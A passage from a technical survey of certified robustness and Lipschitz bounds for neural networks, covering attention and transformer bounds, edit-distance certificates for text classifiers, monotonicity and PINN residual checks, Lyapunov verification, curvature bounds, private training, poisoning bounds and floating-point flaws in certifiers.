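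The best LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 misclassifies 7.3% of the test images and classifies another 11.0% correctly but without a certificate at radius 36/255. Some of that 11.0% may have an adversarial example within the radius, while others are robust but unproven. A strong attack would find some of the vulnerable images, but no exact method can determine whether the rest are robust for a network with 512 million parameters.

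## Attention layers and language models

BRONet and LipNeXt classify images and contain no attention layers. Nearly all language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with small fully connected networks. A text enters a transformer as a list of tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a vector called its embedding. An attention layer adds up its inputs with weights computed from the tokens, whereas a linear layer uses fixed weights. This gives a standard attention layer an infinite Lipschitz constant.

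### Why dot-product attention has no global constant

For tokens x₁, …, xₙ, the standard layer computes

yᵢ = V (pᵢ₁x₁ + ⋯ + pᵢₙxₙ), with pᵢⱼ proportional to exp((Qxᵢ)·(Kxⱼ)/√k).

Q, K and V are learned matrices, k is the number of entries in Qxᵢ, and a softmax makes the weights pᵢ₁, …, pᵢₙ add up to 1.

Take three tokens that are single numbers, 0, t and −t, and let Q, K and V all equal 1. The first token is 0, so its dot products are all 0, each weight is 1/3, and its output is 0. Now move the first token to a small number ε. The weights on the other two tokens become proportional to about 1 + tε and 1 − tε, and the output becomes about

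(ε + t(1 + tε) − t(1 − tε)) / 3 = (1/3 + 2t²/3) ε.

The slope is 1 at t = 1 and 67 at t = 10, and it grows without limit as t increases. At t = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 0 to 5.8.

The term 2t²/3 is the variance of the three tokens. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) used this variance in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* to prove that dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant in any p-norm, unless one of its weight matrices is zero. A token at zero attends to all the others equally, and moving it slightly shifts its attention toward one side. The further apart the other tokens are, the more this shift changes their weighted average. The result still holds when bias terms are added.

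The steep region can be very narrow. With t = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 1 puts almost all its attention weight on the token at 10, and the slope falls from 67 to 0.009. Sampled gradients could easily miss the steep region.

### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation can be arbitrarily steep too, because it divides by the standard deviation of a token's entries, which can be close to zero. A token with entries (s, −s) becomes (1, −1) if s is positive and (−1, 1) if s is negative. Changing s from 0.001 to −0.001 therefore changes the output by 1,000 times as much as the input. In practice the limit is about 316 per layer, but this still allows a very large bound for a deep network. A transformer with 12 blocks typically has 24 normalisation layers, and multiplying their limits gives 316²⁴, or about 10⁶⁰.

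Normalisation also helps by limiting the length of the tokens entering the attention layer, so a bound for a limited region is enough, as Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) point out in *How Smooth Is Attention?*. They suggest bounding RMSNorm, a variant that divides each token by its root mean square, together with the attention layer that follows, by treating all tokens as having length 1. The bound for the pair is finite only if the tokens entering RMSNorm stay away from zero, because dividing a token by its length has a slope of up to 1 divided by that length.

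### Bounds on a limited region

If every token has length at most R, Castin and colleagues prove that the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of one attention head is at most

√3 × ‖V‖ × √(‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n), where A = KᵀQ/√k.

For three scalar tokens between −10 and 10 and unit weights, the formula gives 625. The slope of 67 is a lower bound for the same region, so 625 is at most about nine times too high.

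When R is large, the bound grows in proportion to R² and √n. The √n arises because all n tokens can attend to the same token. Moving that token by 1 can then move all n outputs by 1, a Euclidean distance of √n. Castin and colleagues prove that this growth rate is unavoidable until n becomes exponentially large in R². Text generators use masked attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The formula then has n + 1 in place of 4n + 1, which roughly halves the bound.

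They also give a bound that doesn't depend on n:

‖V‖ × (1 + 3‖A‖R²) × exp(2‖A‖R²).

The second bound is useful only when ‖A‖R² is small. Castin and colleagues' measurements on BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, imply values of at least about 100. With ‖A‖R² = 100 and ‖V‖ = 1, the second bound is about 10⁸⁹, while the first is about 11,000 for 1,000 tokens. The first bound is also of little use in a deep network, because its product over twelve such layers is about 10⁴⁸.

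Castin and colleagues computed Jacobian norms of attention layers on passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. The norm grew roughly as n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens, which is slower than the worst-case rate of √n. It did grow as √n on inputs constructed to make it large. The exception was the trained GPT-2, where the norm could grow faster than √n on real text, apparently because longer texts also had larger token vectors. These norms were measured only at particular inputs, so they can't support a guarantee.

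### Attention layers with a finite constant

Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with a distance. Their L2 attention makes pᵢⱼ proportional to

exp(−‖Qxᵢ − Kxⱼ‖² / √k).

With tokens 0, t and −t and unit weights, the first token now puts almost no weight on the other two when t is large. Its slope is 1.42 at t = 1 and 1.00 at t = 10, and never exceeds 1.65.

This works only if Q and K are the same matrix. Each token is then at distance zero from itself, so it always outweighs tokens that are far away. If Q and K differ, a token can be equally close to two others that are far apart, and the old problem returns. *LipsFormer* (2023) notes that this restriction makes the model perform worse.

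The bound for L2 attention still grows with the number of tokens n, in proportion to log n in the maximum norm and √n log n in the Euclidean norm. With 1,000 tokens, k = 64 and all the weight norms in the formula equal to 1, the Euclidean bound is about 74 per layer. *LipShiFT* (2025) gives this dependence on input size as the reason tight bounds are hard to get in practice.

LipsFormer uses the cosine of the angle between Qxᵢ and Kxⱼ, so long vectors no longer produce large scores. It also replaces layer normalisation with a step that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, and it multiplies each block's output by a small factor before adding it to the skip connection. If there are M blocks, each with a constant of at most κ, and the factor is 1/M, the whole network's constant is at most

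(1 + κ/M)ᴹ ≤ exp(κ).

Depth then has little effect on the bound, but the bound grows exponentially with κ, from 2.7 at κ = 1 to 5 × 10²¹ at κ = 50.

Computing a cosine requires dividing by the vectors' lengths, which brings back the difficulty with normalisation. LipsFormer adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. However, *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) reports that the official code sets this constant to zero, which may rule out any finite bound. The design was meant to make training stable, and it did that well. A small version reached 83.5% accuracy on ImageNet after 300 epochs, and *LipsFormer* reports that training needed no careful tuning of the learning rate.

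### Transformers trained under a limit

LipsFormer does not restrict its weights during training, so its Lipschitz bound is known only after training. Newhouse and colleagues cap the norm of every weight matrix after every training step. One of their methods applies x − αx³ and then x + αx³ to each singular value. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 shrinks to 0.973, while one of 0.1 hardly changes. They pair this method with Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a bounded spectral norm, so they can compute how large α must be to keep the weights under the cap.

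They also changed the architecture:

- Each skip connection takes a weighted average of its input and the block's output, so a block with constant 1 no longer doubles the bound.
- The dot products are divided by k instead of √k. If queries, keys and values (Qxᵢ, Kxⱼ and Vxⱼ) all have size at most 1, the attention step then has constant 1.
- There is no layer normalisation.

Newhouse and colleagues measure a token's size by the root mean square of its entries, and a text's size by its largest token. Their bound therefore does not grow with √n, but it is not comparable with Euclidean bounds.

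They trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text. Accuracy is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norms capped at 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Capped at 8, hard cap | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% |
| Capped at 8, polynomial cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| LipsFormer, adapted to text | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% |
| Capped at 8, spectral normalisation | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% |
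| Capped at 16, four times the training data | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Standard transformer | None | 39.4% |

Without the caps, the capped architecture diverged in training. On a much easier task, predicting the next character of Shakespeare, a model with 2 million parameters reached 60% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound below 2. Two months earlier, *Duality, Weight Decay, and Metrized Deep Learning* (Newhouse, 2025) had reported larger bounds: 4 for the Shakespeare model, 600 for the model with 21% accuracy on internet text, and 10²⁷⁴ for the model with 39.4% accuracy on internet text.

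Most of the 264 digits come from attention. The bound for an attention layer grows with the square of the token size, and the calculation has to use the largest size the weights allow. With a cap of 16, this maximum grows about 47-fold per block and reaches roughly 10¹⁸ by the twelfth attention layer. The largest entry Newhouse and colleagues saw in a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160. The true constant may be far smaller than 10²⁶⁴, but a batch of ordinary text can't prove it.

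The bound of 10 comes from spectral normalisation, which relies on two steps of power iteration. In practice the weight norms exceeded their cap by about 10%, so a valid certificate has to use upper bounds on the final norms. The published formula for the fully connected blocks also divides by 1.1289, the steepest slope of the activation function, although the network already performs this division. Correcting this raises the bound of 10 by about 6%.

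The choice of norm matters more. The model outputs one score for each of about 50,000 possible next tokens, and the bound limits only the root mean square of the changes in these scores. If only two scores change, an input change of size r can shrink the gap between them by about 3,200r. If the top score leads the next by 5, the bound would certify the predicted token for input changes up to r = 0.0016, compared with embedding sizes of up to 1.

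### Certified radii for vision transformers

Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The bounds above make this plausible for Lipschitz certificates. Multiplying a bound of 74 per layer across twelve layers of L2 attention gives about 10²², whereas the convolutional BRONet has a bound of 1.

Certified networks called transformers are not necessarily counterexamples, because some don't use attention. *LipShiFT* describes a certifiably robust vision transformer that replaces attention with shifts of some of the channels, which LipNeXt also uses. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) cites work on certifiably robust transformers with 1-Lipschitz self-attention, so the dispute would be about the size of the certified radii, not whether such certificates exist. Randomised smoothing is outside the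 comparison because it works with any base classifier, including a transformer.

### What distance means for text

A small change to an embedding usually gives a vector that belongs to no token, whereas a slightly changed image is still an image. A ball around a sentence's embeddings may therefore contain no other sentence. A certificate for such a ball is valid but does not cover typos or changed words.

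Making the region larger causes the opposite problem, as Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) explain in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*. If an attacker may replace one character anywhere in a sentence, bound propagation needs a range for every position, and each range has to cover the whole alphabet because any position might change. The resulting box contains every sentence of that length. Earlier work therefore allowed only replacements from short lists of synonyms. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite two such methods for transformers, from 2020 and 2021. Neither can handle insertions or deletions, because these change the number of inputs.

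The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, counts the insertions, deletions and replacements of single characters needed to turn one text into another. "Cat" and "cart" are at distance 1. Abad Rocamora and colleagues bound how much one edit can change the scores of a convolutional text classifier. Inside the network they use a related distance between lists of vectors, in which inserting or deleting a vector costs its length and replacing it costs the distance between the old vector and the new one. The bound on the lead of class y over class j is then a product of three parts:

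G = ‖w_y − w_j‖ × M(C₁) × ⋯ × M(C_l) × M(E).

- M(E) is the largest cost of a single edit, which is either the length of the longest character embedding or the largest distance between two of them.
- M(Cᵢ) is the sum of the matrix norms at each position of the kernel in layer i, because one changed vector affects every output whose window includes it.
- w_y and w_j are the last layer's weights for the two classes.

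To find the certified radius, the lead over each rival class is divided by G and rounded down, and the smallest result is the radius. If G is 1 and the smallest lead is 2.7, the radius is 2, so no two edits can change the class. The calculation takes one forward pass and works for texts of any length.

On AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, the method certified 38.80% of the test articles at distance 1 and 13.93% at distance 2. It was about 10,000 times faster than earlier methods. However, AG News has four equally common topics, so giving every article the same topic would yield a certified accuracy of 25% at any distance, which is better than the method's result at distance 2. The method also does not cover transformers. Extending it would require a bound on how much one inserted character can change an attention layer's output, since the new token enters every average.

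*CERT-ED* (2024) uses randomised smoothing to certify text classifiers under edit distance. The smoothed classifier takes a vote over many copies of the text, each with random parts deleted. If it deletes each part with probability p and an attacker replaces r parts, then with probability pʳ it deletes all the replaced parts, and the copy is the same as one made from the original. Each class's share of the vote can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. For p = 0.9 and r = 3 this is 0.271, so a class that leads by more than 0.542 keeps its lead. *CERT-ED* proves that replacements are the worst case, so the same guarantee covers any mix of r edits.

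The base classifier can be a transformer, since the argument doesn't depend on the classifier's internals. But at p = 0.9 it receives only a tenth of each text on average, and with a lower p the guarantee covers fewer edits for the same lead in the vote. As with images, the guarantee is statistical and applies to the vote, not to the transformer's answer on the full text.

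## Verifying derivative signs, derivative equations and weight gradients

A Lipschitz constant limits the size of a network's derivatives but not their signs. The functions x and −x both have constant 1, though their derivatives have opposite signs. The sign matters when a lender has to show that a risk score never falls as debt rises, or when an engineer has to show that a controller always brings a machine back to rest. Most proofs of such properties start from the same Jacobian ranges that give local Lipschitz bounds, but use them differently.

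### Monotonicity

A network is monotone in one of its inputs if raising that input, with the others fixed, never lowers the output. On a box, this holds exactly when the partial derivative with respect to that input is never negative where it exists. Proving monotonicity therefore requires a nonnegative lower bound on the derivative over the whole box, and a single point with a negative derivative disproves it.

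The ramp function is monotone, but interval arithmetic cannot prove it on the region from −0.5 to 1.5. Both neurons are undecided there, so the computed bounds on the slope are −1 and 1. Splitting on the first neuron proves monotonicity. If the first neuron is off, x is at most 0, so the second neuron is off too and the slope is 0. If the first neuron is on, the slope is 1 minus the second neuron's slope, so it lies between 0 and 1. The proof works only if the program recomputes the second neuron's range after the split.

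*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) finds the smallest partial derivative with a mixed-integer program, much as LipMIP finds the largest gradient norm. For the ramp function, the constraints exclude the one combination of neurons with slope −1, so the minimum is 0. For smooth activation functions, the method bounds the activation with piecewise-linear functions, so it is still sound but no longer exact.

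Shi and colleagues tested their linear bounds on a network that predicts from census data whether a person has a high income. For each of 100 people, they varied one feature over its full range in the dataset and kept the others fixed. The table shows how often each method proved that the score for high income rises with the feature.

| Feature | RecurJac | Linear bound propagation |
|---|---|---|
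| Age | 32% | 40% |
| Years of education | 55% | 58% |
| Capital gain | 0% | 5% |
| Capital loss | 4% | 7% |
| Hours worked per week | 95% | 98% |

Neither method proved that the score falls with any feature for anyone. Shi and colleagues conclude that the network learned little monotonicity in capital gains and losses, but the bounds may have been too loose to prove it. An exact check was possible because varying a single feature moves the input along a line. A program can follow the line, find every point where a neuron switches, and check the slope between those points. The proofs also cover only these 100 people. A guarantee for every possible applicant would require a box in which all the features vary, and the bounds would be much looser there.

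For smooth networks, *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) proves that a partial derivative is positive throughout a region by using a bound on how fast that derivative can change. If the derivative is 0.6 at some point and changes by at most 3 per unit of distance, it stays positive within a ball of radius 0.2 around that point. The algorithm covers the region with such balls. This works only if the derivative is bounded away from zero, because the radius of the balls shrinks to zero as the derivative does.

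A proof of monotonicity also makes the output easy to bound, because a function that rises with every input has its smallest and largest values on a box at two opposite corners. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) extends this to other functions by writing each as a difference of two non-decreasing ones, P − N. The upper bound is P at the top corner minus N at the bottom corner. For the ramp function on inputs from −0.5 to 1.5, P = relu(x) and N = relu(x − 1) give a loose output range of −0.5 to 1.5, while setting P to the ramp itself and N to zero gives the exact range of 0 to 1. The paper derives a decomposition like the second one from the total amount by which the function rises and falls.

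### Residuals of differential equations

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) approximates the solution of a differential equation. It takes a time t and a position x and returns a value u(t, x). The network is trained to satisfy the equation at a sample of points, so an error between those points may go unnoticed. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) bounds the error over the whole domain with the ∂-CROWN method.

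One of their examples is Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow. Its residual is

r(t, x) = ∂u/∂t + u × ∂u/∂x − (0.01/π) × ∂²u/∂x²,

which is 0 everywhere for an exact solution. The certificate has three parts: a bound on |r|² over all times from 0 to 1 and positions from −1 to 1, a bound on the error at time 0, and a bound on the error at the two ends. The residual is the hardest part because it combines the network's value with its first and second derivatives. The method bounds it as follows:

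1. Bound the value that each neuron receives between two linear functions of t and x.
2. Apply the chain rule layer by layer to get linear bounds on the first derivatives. This requires lines above and below the slope of tanh, the network's activation function.
3. Do the same for the second derivative, which also requires lines around the second derivative of tanh.
4. Combine the terms, using McCormick inequalities for the product of u and ∂u/∂x.
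5. Find the largest value that these bounds allow on the box.
6. Take the box where this value is furthest from the sampled residuals, cut it into four, and repeat.

Eiras and colleagues applied the method to four published networks with five to eight hidden layers of 20 to 100 neurons. They ran it on a laptop processor, using two million splits for each residual. The table gives the squared residuals.

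| Equation | Largest of a million samples | Certified bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.018 | 0.103 | 3 days |
| Schrödinger | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

The last two bounds are within about 1% of the sampled maximum, so they are nearly exact. The first two are six to seven times as large as the sampled maximum, which could be because the bounds are loose or because the samples missed the largest values. Sampling can badly underestimate the maximum. For the diffusion–sorption network, the largest squared residual found with 10,000 samples was 0.0011, about 19,000 times smaller than with a million.

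The long running times come from the number of splits. After 10,000 seconds on Burgers' equation, the certified bound was still 13. General-purpose linear bound propagation, which takes longer per box, gave 178, and plain intervals gave 2,780.

A small residual does not by itself mean that the solution is accurate. Consider the equation u′ = au, and suppose that a network starts from the right value and has a residual of at most ε. After time T, its error is at most

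ε × (e^(aT) − 1) / a.

For a = −1, errors decay and their total never exceeds ε, but for a = 1 and T = 10, the error can reach 22,000ε. A large residual can also be misleading. The Allen–Cahn network's squared residual exceeds 10 at some points, yet its average solution error is only 0.0079.

Converting a residual into a solution error therefore requires a theorem about the particular equation. Liu, Huang and Protopapas (2023), in *Residual-Based Error Bound for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, provide such theorems for most linear ordinary differential equations, some nonlinear ones, and first-order linear equations in several variables. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) combines such estimates with verified bounds on the residual, the initial error and the boundary error to guarantee the accuracy of the solution itself. *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs*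 (2026) adds lower bounds on the error, which can prove that a network is not accurate enough. Lower bounds may require the sign of the residual as well as its size, because positive and negative residuals can cancel over time.

For simple equations, the whole calculation is easy. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) treats −u″ = f, whose exact solution in the example is sin(πx). Interval arithmetic on 10,000 small pieces of the domain certified a residual of at most 0.077. The root-mean-square residual at the 50 training points was about 0.019, and the residual rose most steeply near the two ends of the domain. If the domain has length 1 and the approximate solution is exact at both ends, its error is at most an eighth of the largest residual, so a residual of at most 0.077 would guarantee an error below 0.01.

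Recent work also extends residual checks to other kinds of network and to formally checked proofs. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) certifies networks that map a forcing function, such as a pattern of heating, to a solution. It fixes the forcing function, so it has no range of inputs to propagate and can use plain intervals. *TorchLean* (2026) connects residual bounds to theorems in the proof checker Lean, which checks whether the computed bounds imply the stated property. Its demonstrations with second derivatives cover only smooth functions of a few variables.

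### Lyapunov conditions in control

In control, the usual proof of stability relies on a Lyapunov function V, which acts like an energy. V is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path the system can take. If the state x changes at rate g(x), including the controller's effect, then V changes at rate ∇V(x) · g(x). The condition to verify is

∇V(x) · g(x) < 0

at every state in a region except the target. If the system cannot leave the region, every path that starts there then ends at the target. A Lipschitz bound L on V is no help, because it only places the rate between −L‖g(x)‖ and L‖g(x)‖.

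For a controller that acts in discrete steps, comparing V before and after each step is enough, and this takes no derivatives. Continuous time requires the gradient of V. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) bounds this gradient the way Shi and colleagues bound Jacobians, by adding the backward pass to the computation. If a box is too large for a proof, the program splits it along the input that contributes most to the range of the linear bound.

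The condition can't be proved strictly at the target state, because V's rate of change is exactly zero there. For the system x′ = −x with V = x², the rate is −2x². However small the boxes become, one of them still contains x = 0, and no upper bound on the rate over that box can be strictly negative. An earlier paper from the same group, *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), avoids this by proving the condition only where V lies between two levels, c₁ and c₂. The verifier also has to prove that no path with V ≤ c₂ leaves the whole box being checked. Every path that starts with V ≤ c₂ then reaches the small set where V ≤ c₁ and stays there. This shows that the system ends up close to the target, but not that it converges to it. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) proves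 convergence with a separate argument for the states near the target, based on the leading terms of the system's equations.

The verifier accepts only boxes, and the band between c₁ and c₂ is not a box. The program therefore checks that, at every point in a box, V is below c₁, above c₂, or falling. It discards a box as soon as it proves that one of these conditions holds throughout. If it finds a counterexample near the edge of the band, it narrows the band to exclude that point. The boxes already verified remain valid because the new band lies inside the old one.

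The table compares how long this procedure and dReal, the solver that most earlier work used, take. Where Li and colleagues tested two limits on the controller's force, the table shows results for the weaker limit.

| System | State variables | dReal | alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.9 s |
| Double integrator | 2 | 359 s | 3.0 s |
| Pendulum | 2 | 1,709 s | 3.9 s |
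| Path tracking | 2 | 142 s | 3.7 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | No result | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | Not reported | 58 hours, partial proof |

Li and colleagues put the speed-up at 40 to 10,000 times, though their path-tracking figures imply as little as 30. The speed-up matters less than how quickly the running time grows with the number of state variables, from seconds for two to most of a day for four. For the quadrotor, the proof shows only that the system never leaves one particular set, not that it approaches the target. For a quadrotor in three dimensions, with 12 state variables, they have no proof, but they simulated more than a million paths and all of them converged. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes an addition to the verifier that cuts the running time for Lyapunov functions by over 50%, but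 at this rate of growth, one extra state variable would increase the running time by much more than that.

Linear bounds are loose here partly because the condition multiplies two changing quantities in each coordinate. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) instead builds its bound from the exact value and slope at the centre of each box and a limit on how fast the slope can change. Each box takes longer to check, but the search needs far fewer boxes.

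### Curvature bounds

The limit on how fast the slope can change is called the curvature constant. It is the smallest M such that

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ M ‖x − y‖

for all x and y. M is thus the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. ReLU networks generally have no finite M, because their gradient jumps. The slope of the ramp function goes from 0 to 1 at x = 0 without passing through any value in between. Curvature bounds therefore require smooth activation functions such as tanh.

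Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, use M to certify larger radii. Their certificate has the same form as the second-order CLEVER score, but with a proven M instead of a sampled one. If the winning class leads by s at some input and the gradient of this lead has length b there, the prediction cannot change within

(√(b² + 2Ms) − b) / M.

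With s = 0.5, b = 0.2 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, the Lipschitz certificate gives a radius of 0.5. The curvature certificate gives 0.82 if M = 1 but only 0.30 if M = 10, and the two certificates give the same radius at M = 3.2. The curvature certificate gives the larger radius when the function is much flatter at the input than at its steepest point and does not bend too sharply.

Bounding M for a deep network requires a composition rule. If g comes first and f second, with Lipschitz constants L_g and L_f and curvature constants M_g and M_f, then

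M ≤ L_f M_g + M_f L_g².

The first term accounts for changes in the Jacobian of g, which f can amplify by L_f. The second accounts for changes in the Jacobian of f, whose input moves up to L_g times as far as x does. The chain rule then multiplies by the Jacobian of g, which gives the second factor of L_g. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, the bound for the whole network is the sum of the layers' curvature constants, so it does not grow exponentially with depth.

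Entesari and colleagues penalized this bound when training a small 1-Lipschitz network with SLL layers. On CIFAR-10, certified robust accuracy rose from 45.0% to 46.6% at radius 36/255 and from 26.5% to 31.6% at radius 108/255, while clean accuracy fell from 57.2% to 53.2%. Their best result at the smaller radius was 52.1%, from a fully connected network with 4 million parameters. BRONet reaches 70.6% at that radius with 68 million parameters, so curvature bounds have not yet shown an advantage in networks of that size.

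The same paper introduces an anchored Lipschitz constant, which is computed only over pairs of points that include the input of interest. For the ramp function at x = 3, the steepest line to any other point on the graph goes to x = 0 and has slope 1/3. With the score f(x) − 0.5, this certifies a radius of 1.5, while the global constant certifies 0.5 and the true distance to the boundary is 2.5.

A curvature bound can also prove that an attack will succeed. Moving a distance r against the gradient lowers the lead to at most s − br + Mr²/2, and if this is negative, the class must change. For one CIFAR-10 network, such proofs showed that the robust accuracy at radius 36/255 was at most 49.7%, while the certificates showed it was at least 47.2%. An ordinary attack gave a tighter upper limit of 48.5%, so the main benefit of these proofs is that they need no search.

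Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, go one step further and also bound how fast the second derivatives change. Let N be that bound, and let λ be the largest upward curvature at the centre of a ball of radius r, or 0 if there is none. The function can then rise by at most each of these amounts:

- Lr, from the Lipschitz constant alone
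- br + Mr²/2, from the gradient at the centre and the curvature constant
- br + λr²/2 + Nr³/6, from the second derivatives at the centre as well.

With L = 1, b = 0.2, M = 1, λ = 0.1 and N = 2, the three limits are 0.50, 0.23 and 0.15 at r = 0.5. At r = 2 they are 2.0, 2.4 and 3.3, so the order is reversed. A program that has computed the last limit can compute the other two with almost no extra work and keep the smallest of the three.

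Both limits that use curvature include the gradient at the centre of the ball, and leaving it out can make a certificate false. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) examines a certificate that drops the gradient of the loss because training has reached a minimum. At a minimum, the average gradient over the training examples is zero, but individual examples can have nonzero gradients, such as 1 and −1. In one of Opazo's cases, the certificate underestimated the possible increase in loss by a factor of more than 210, although the curvature bound was valid.

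### Stability of explanations

The gradient of the winning class score can also explain a prediction. A saliency map highlights the pixels with the largest gradient entries, which influence the score most. An attacker can alter an image imperceptibly so that the scores barely change but the map looks completely different.

A curvature bound M prevents this, but a Lipschitz bound on the scores does not. If the image moves by a distance r, its gradient changes by at most Mr. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) derives such a bound from the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The spectral norm would also work and is never larger. For a ReLU network, neither norm helps at a kink. The ramp function has slope 1 at x = 0.99 and slope 0 at x = 1.01, so moving x by 0.02 reduces the gradient, and therefore the explanation, to zero.

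*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) bounds how much the gradient can change when the input or the network's weights change by a limited amount. The paper produced certificates on six datasets and describes them as the first formal ones for general networks.

Randomised smoothing can also certify that explanations are stable. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) averages saliency maps over noisy copies of an image and certifies how many of the K most important pixels must stay among the top K. The guarantee depends on a clear gap in the ranking, and it was useless for the standard smoothing methods at their recommended settings, so the paper had to modify them. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies individual pixels instead. It also notes that training with a penalty can make explanations more stable in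 practice but provides no guarantee. As with certified predictions, stability does not imply correctness, since a map that highlights the same corner of every image is perfectly stable but explains nothing about the predictions.

### Weight gradients and private training

Training uses a different gradient, that of the loss with respect to the weights. A bound on this gradient limits how much any one training example can influence the network, as differential privacy requires. Training is differentially private if adding or removing one person's data barely changes the probability of any resulting network.

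The standard method computes a separate gradient for each example, shortens any that is longer than a limit C (clipping), averages them, and adds random noise in proportion to C. Separate gradients take a lot of memory, and clipping can distort the average. If two examples have gradients of 10 and −1 for some weight, the average is 4.5. Clipping at 1 changes the gradients to 1 and −1, so the average is 0 and the weight does not move.

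In 2024, Louis Béthune and colleagues proposed using networks whose gradients have a known limit, so that no clipping is necessary. For a linear layer, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight matrix is the outer product of the layer's input and the loss gradient with respect to the layer's output, so its Frobenius norm is the product of their lengths. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz and has no bias, and every activation function maps zero to zero, no hidden vector is longer than the network's input. Backpropagation also cannot lengthen the loss gradient, which for cross-entropy has length at most √2 with respect to the scores. With inputs of length at most 1, each layer's weight gradient therefore has norm at most √2, or about 1.41. For ten layers together, the limit is √(10 × 2), or about 4.5.

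The noise must match this limit instead of a freely chosen C. If the actual gradients have a length of about 0.1, noise scaled to 4.5 is 45 times as large as it would be with clipping at 0.1, and it may drown out the gradients. A loose bound therefore reduces accuracy, and layers that preserve the gradient's length have an advantage over layers that shrink it. The limit on the weights must also hold at every training step. If power iteration underestimates a layer's norm, the noise may be too weak and the privacy guarantee may be false.

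### Poisoned training data

An attacker who controls part of the training data can influence the trained network. Philip Sosnin and colleagues showed in 2024 how to bound this effect by tracking every set of weights that training could reach. Their method keeps a range for each weight, starting from the weight's known initial value. At each training step, it bounds the gradients over all weights in these ranges and all the data changes the attacker may make. It then widens the ranges to include every possible update. After the last step, bound propagation over the weight ranges shows which predictions the attacker could have changed.

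A model with one weight w shows both the idea and its main weakness. The model predicts w for every input, and its loss for an example with label y is (w − y)²/2, so the gradient is w − y. Each batch has ten labels between 0 and 1, and the attacker may replace one of them. The average label can then vary over a range of width 0.1. With a step size of 0.1, the update is

w ← w − 0.1 × (w − average label) = 0.9w + 0.1 × average label.

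In the second form, old differences shrink by a tenth at every step, so the attacker can never spread w over a range wider than 0.1. Plain interval arithmetic on the first form treats the two occurrences of w as unrelated, so the computed range grows by a tenth at every step and is about 1,400 wide after 100 steps. The resulting guarantee is sound but too loose to be useful. Short training runs, large batches, few poisoned examples and tighter bounds on each update all keep the ranges narrower.

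Clipping is useful here even though private training can do without it. If the attacker may replace an example with anything, its gradient is unbounded, and so are the weight ranges. With gradients clipped to length 1 and a batch of 1,000, replacing five examples with arbitrary ones moves the average gradient by at most 0.01 when the weights are the same.

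## Checking that rounding does not break the guarantee

The theorems behind these guarantees are about real numbers, but networks and certifiers run in floating-point arithmetic. The usual format, float32, keeps 24 binary digits of each number (about seven decimal digits), and the computer rounds the result of nearly every operation to fit. Rounding can make a certificate false because the certifier may compute a Lipschitz bound that is too low, or the network may compute scores that differ from those in the theorem. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists alpha-beta-CROWN among the many verifiers that assume exact arithmetic for both computations.

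### Flaws in the GloRo certifier

Leino and colleagues published code that trains GloRo networks and certifies their predictions. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) report three flaws in this code, each of which can produce false certificates.

One flaw is in the power iteration that computes the layer norms. After each step, the program rescales a vector to length 1, adding 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing to avoid division by zero. If a layer's weights are small, the vector can be much shorter than 10⁻⁹. The rescaled vector is then far too short, and the program underestimates the norm. For a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, the computed norm is about 6% too low.

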